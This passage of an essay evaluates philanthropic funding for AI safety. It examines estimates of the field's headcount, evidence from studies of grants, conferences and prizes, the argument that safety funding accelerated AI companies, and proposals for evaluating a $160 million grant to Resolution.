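A larger field is the easiest achievement to see. McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated the number of full-time workers or their equivalent at AI safety organisations:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | about 100 | about 500 |
| **Total** | **about 400** | **about 1,100** |

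McAleese made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. He did not survey the organisations. He thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme included in the count, for sharing data, and mentioned no funder.

Part of the growth comes from better counting, since McAleese included more organisations in the later version. The table implies growth of about 26% a year for technical staff and 71% for the rest, while the curves he fitted to the 2025 data give only 21% and about 30%. But the curves overstate the field's early size and understate its growth, because he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 technical safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened.

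The count also depends on which organisations are included. McAleese counted people at organisations that focus on AI safety or have a team for it, so he missed academics who do similar work under another name. But his policy figure includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for work on present harms. A commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

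Private donors cannot take credit for everyone in the table. Three public bodies, the European AI Office and the British and American AI institutes, employ about 85 of the 500 policy workers. The British institute has another 50 technical staff. Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ about 90 of the technical researchers and pay them with company money. Donors may have helped to train some of these people or persuade their employers to hire them, but the count does not show who would have entered the field anyway.

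The field may also be shrinking relative to the number of people making AI more capable. One reader of McAleese's post thought that number was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If it grew by 35% a year and technical safety staff grew by 21%, there would be 28% fewer safety researchers per person working on capabilities after three years.

Recent evidence on how many people work on AI safety is thinner, though the field still seems small. In March 2026, Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's image, not a new count, but it fits McAleese's figure of several hundred technical researchers better than a figure in the thousands.

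### Lessons from science in general

Economists and sociologists have studied grants, conferences and prizes in larger sciences, where they can compare people or topics that received them with similar ones that did not. These studies have much stronger designs than any in this field.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers asked how much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic. He studied applications for grants that the US National Institutes of Health offers for research on subjects it chooses, comparing the wording of the grant announcements with each scientist's earlier papers to see who applied. Scientists needed a lot of extra money to change topic even slightly. The targeted grants could still be worth making, because they attracted more productive scientists.

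Myers' result probably applies to established professors in AI safety too, which suggests that the small grants in the Future of Life Institute's first competition were not enough to make a successful laboratory change its work much. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy's worry about researchers who relabel existing projects. But doctoral students have no laboratory to redirect, and moving into AI safety is a smaller change for a machine learning researcher than switching diseases is for a biologist. Small grants to young researchers may therefore have more effect than Myers' figures suggest.

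A cancelled meeting provides good evidence that conferences lead to collaboration. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans at short notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme already existed, so it was known who would have attended. *Lost in the Storm* (2018), by Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Ben McQuillin, compared later collaborations among these people with those among participants in a similar conference that went ahead. The cancellation made the would-be participants about 16% less likely to write a paper together.

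This is strong evidence that meetings cause collaborations rather than just bringing together people who would have worked together anyway. The implications for a meeting of 80 invited guests are less clear. The guests spend much more time with each other than people at a convention of thousands do, which should increase the effect, but many of them already know each other, which should reduce it. The Puerto Rico conference also mattered mainly because of an open letter and a $10 million gift, neither of which would show up in a study of joint papers.

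Conveners could estimate the effect of their programs by choosing some participants by lot. Foresight, for example, could fill 20 of its roughly 36 fellowships as usual, then choose another 32 applicants whom it finds hard to separate and draw 16 of them by lot for the remaining places. Five years later, a researcher could compare those 16 with the applicants who lost the draw. With groups this small, one year's draw would reveal only a large effect, but repeating it over several years could reveal smaller ones. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but this figure is difficult to interpret without knowing what similar applicants did after MATS turned them down.

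Prizes seem to help scientific topics grow. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi studied more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, matching each topic linked to a prize with similar topics that had none. Five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers than the matched topics. Growth was stronger when the prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money.

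The prizes may not have caused all of this. Judges follow their subject closely and may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before its publication record shows it. The finding also applies poorly to molecular manufacturing. A young chemist who admires a prizewinner can usually find a laboratory, a grant and a journal in the same topic, but hardly anyone was hiring people to build molecular factories. Foresight's Feynman Prizes also rewarded many kinds of nanoscale research, so any newcomers they drew probably went into DNA structures or nanowires.

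### Did the spending speed up AI?

All the estimates so far assume that more activity is good, but some critics of the field, including people within it, argue that early worry about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it.

People and institutes concerned about AI risk also appear to have helped AI companies get started. Two founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became one of its first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI eleven months after he spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, partly because he did not want Google to control the technology. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding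 and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who is a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI.

Safety research can also make products better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They wanted to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which prompted a surge of investment. Zhang and colleagues worried that a $40,000 grant for work on steering language models could also improve products. Zhang guessed that the fund was right to make the grant. But in a public discussion, several managers could not give donors strong assurance that the fund's work hadn't done more harm than good.

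Defenders reply that large technology companies would have built these systems anyway. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without help from existential risk donors. Computing power was getting cheaper, and Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was 33 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. Defenders also argue that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it was better for the builders to include people who took the danger seriously. Anthropic and DeepMind have two of the larger technical safety teams in McAleese's list.

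The reply is convincing about whether AI would have come anyway, but less so about when. A counterfactual calculation has to count harm in the same way as benefit. Suppose the meetings and introductions raised the chance that OpenAI would exist by 20 percentage points, and OpenAI made powerful AI arrive a year earlier. The expected loss would then be 2.4 months of preparation (0.2 × 12). Nobody knows the true numbers, but that lost time could matter more or less than all the safety research donors had funded by then.

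If the Puerto Rico conference made AI safety respectable among leading researchers, it probably also made human-level AI a more respectable goal. Funders can't dismiss that harm by saying the conference was too small to affect the companies without conceding that its benefits were small too. The harm from introductions and early investments is much better documented than any harm from grants to academics, few of whom were in a position to start a company. A donor can therefore accept much of the criticism and still think that funding a university laboratory was a good idea.

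### How to evaluate a $160 million grant

Many of these questions can't be answered now because nobody recorded the right facts when the grants were made. Coefficient Giving could record them for its grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that opened in June 2026 to work on AI alignment. Pirate Wires reports in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) that Alexander Berger called the $160 million grant Coefficient's largest yet for technical AI safety. The grant is almost 200 times the combined value of the 23 grants that Sempere reviewed.

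Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient is its only funder for now, so the grant probably made a large difference to whether Resolution could work at this scale. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. That speed may be justified if powerful AI is close, but it leaves more for a later evaluation to check.

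Resolution hopes to speed up progress towards more reliable alignment, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either result could be valuable, but almost any outcome could be described as one or the other, so Coefficient needs to decide in advance what would count as failure. The conditions on the $52 million are not enough to define it, because an organisation can hire excellent people and use a lot of computing without discovering anything.

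An evaluator who counts hires could also overestimate how much Resolution has added to the field. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. A researcher who joins it from another safety group adds to the field only if she gets more done there or her old employer finds a good replacement. FAR AI, which announced plans to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers, may be competing for the same people.

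Coefficient and Resolution could record the following before the results are in:

| Record at the start | Later use |
|---|---|
| Each researcher's last job and best other offer | Separates new people from people who only moved |
| The chance that another funder would have paid, and for how much | Gives the counterfactual effect |
| Specific results expected by set dates, with probabilities | Shows whether staff were too optimistic |
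| What Coefficient would have funded with the money instead | Gives a comparison for the whole grant |
| Ways the research might help companies build more powerful AI | Makes harm part of the evaluation |

The forecasts need to be precise enough for an outsider to judge. FAR AI's aim of "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028 is too vague, since its supporters and critics could look at the same papers and count five or none. A better forecast would specify a problem, what a solution must do, and who will decide whether it has been solved. If Coefficient's staff gave 20 such forecasts a 30% chance each, about six should come true. If only one did, Coefficient would have good reason to distrust its staff's estimates for the next large grant.

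Some of the research may be too sensitive to publish, and salaries and job offers are private. Resolution could give that material to an evaluator who publishes only totals and conclusions. The evaluator should not depend on Coefficient for future work, but many of the people who know the subject best do. A team of two or three might therefore combine someone from the field with scientists from outside it. One per cent of the grant, or $1.6 million, would pay for this generously and is twice the total of the grants in Sempere's review.
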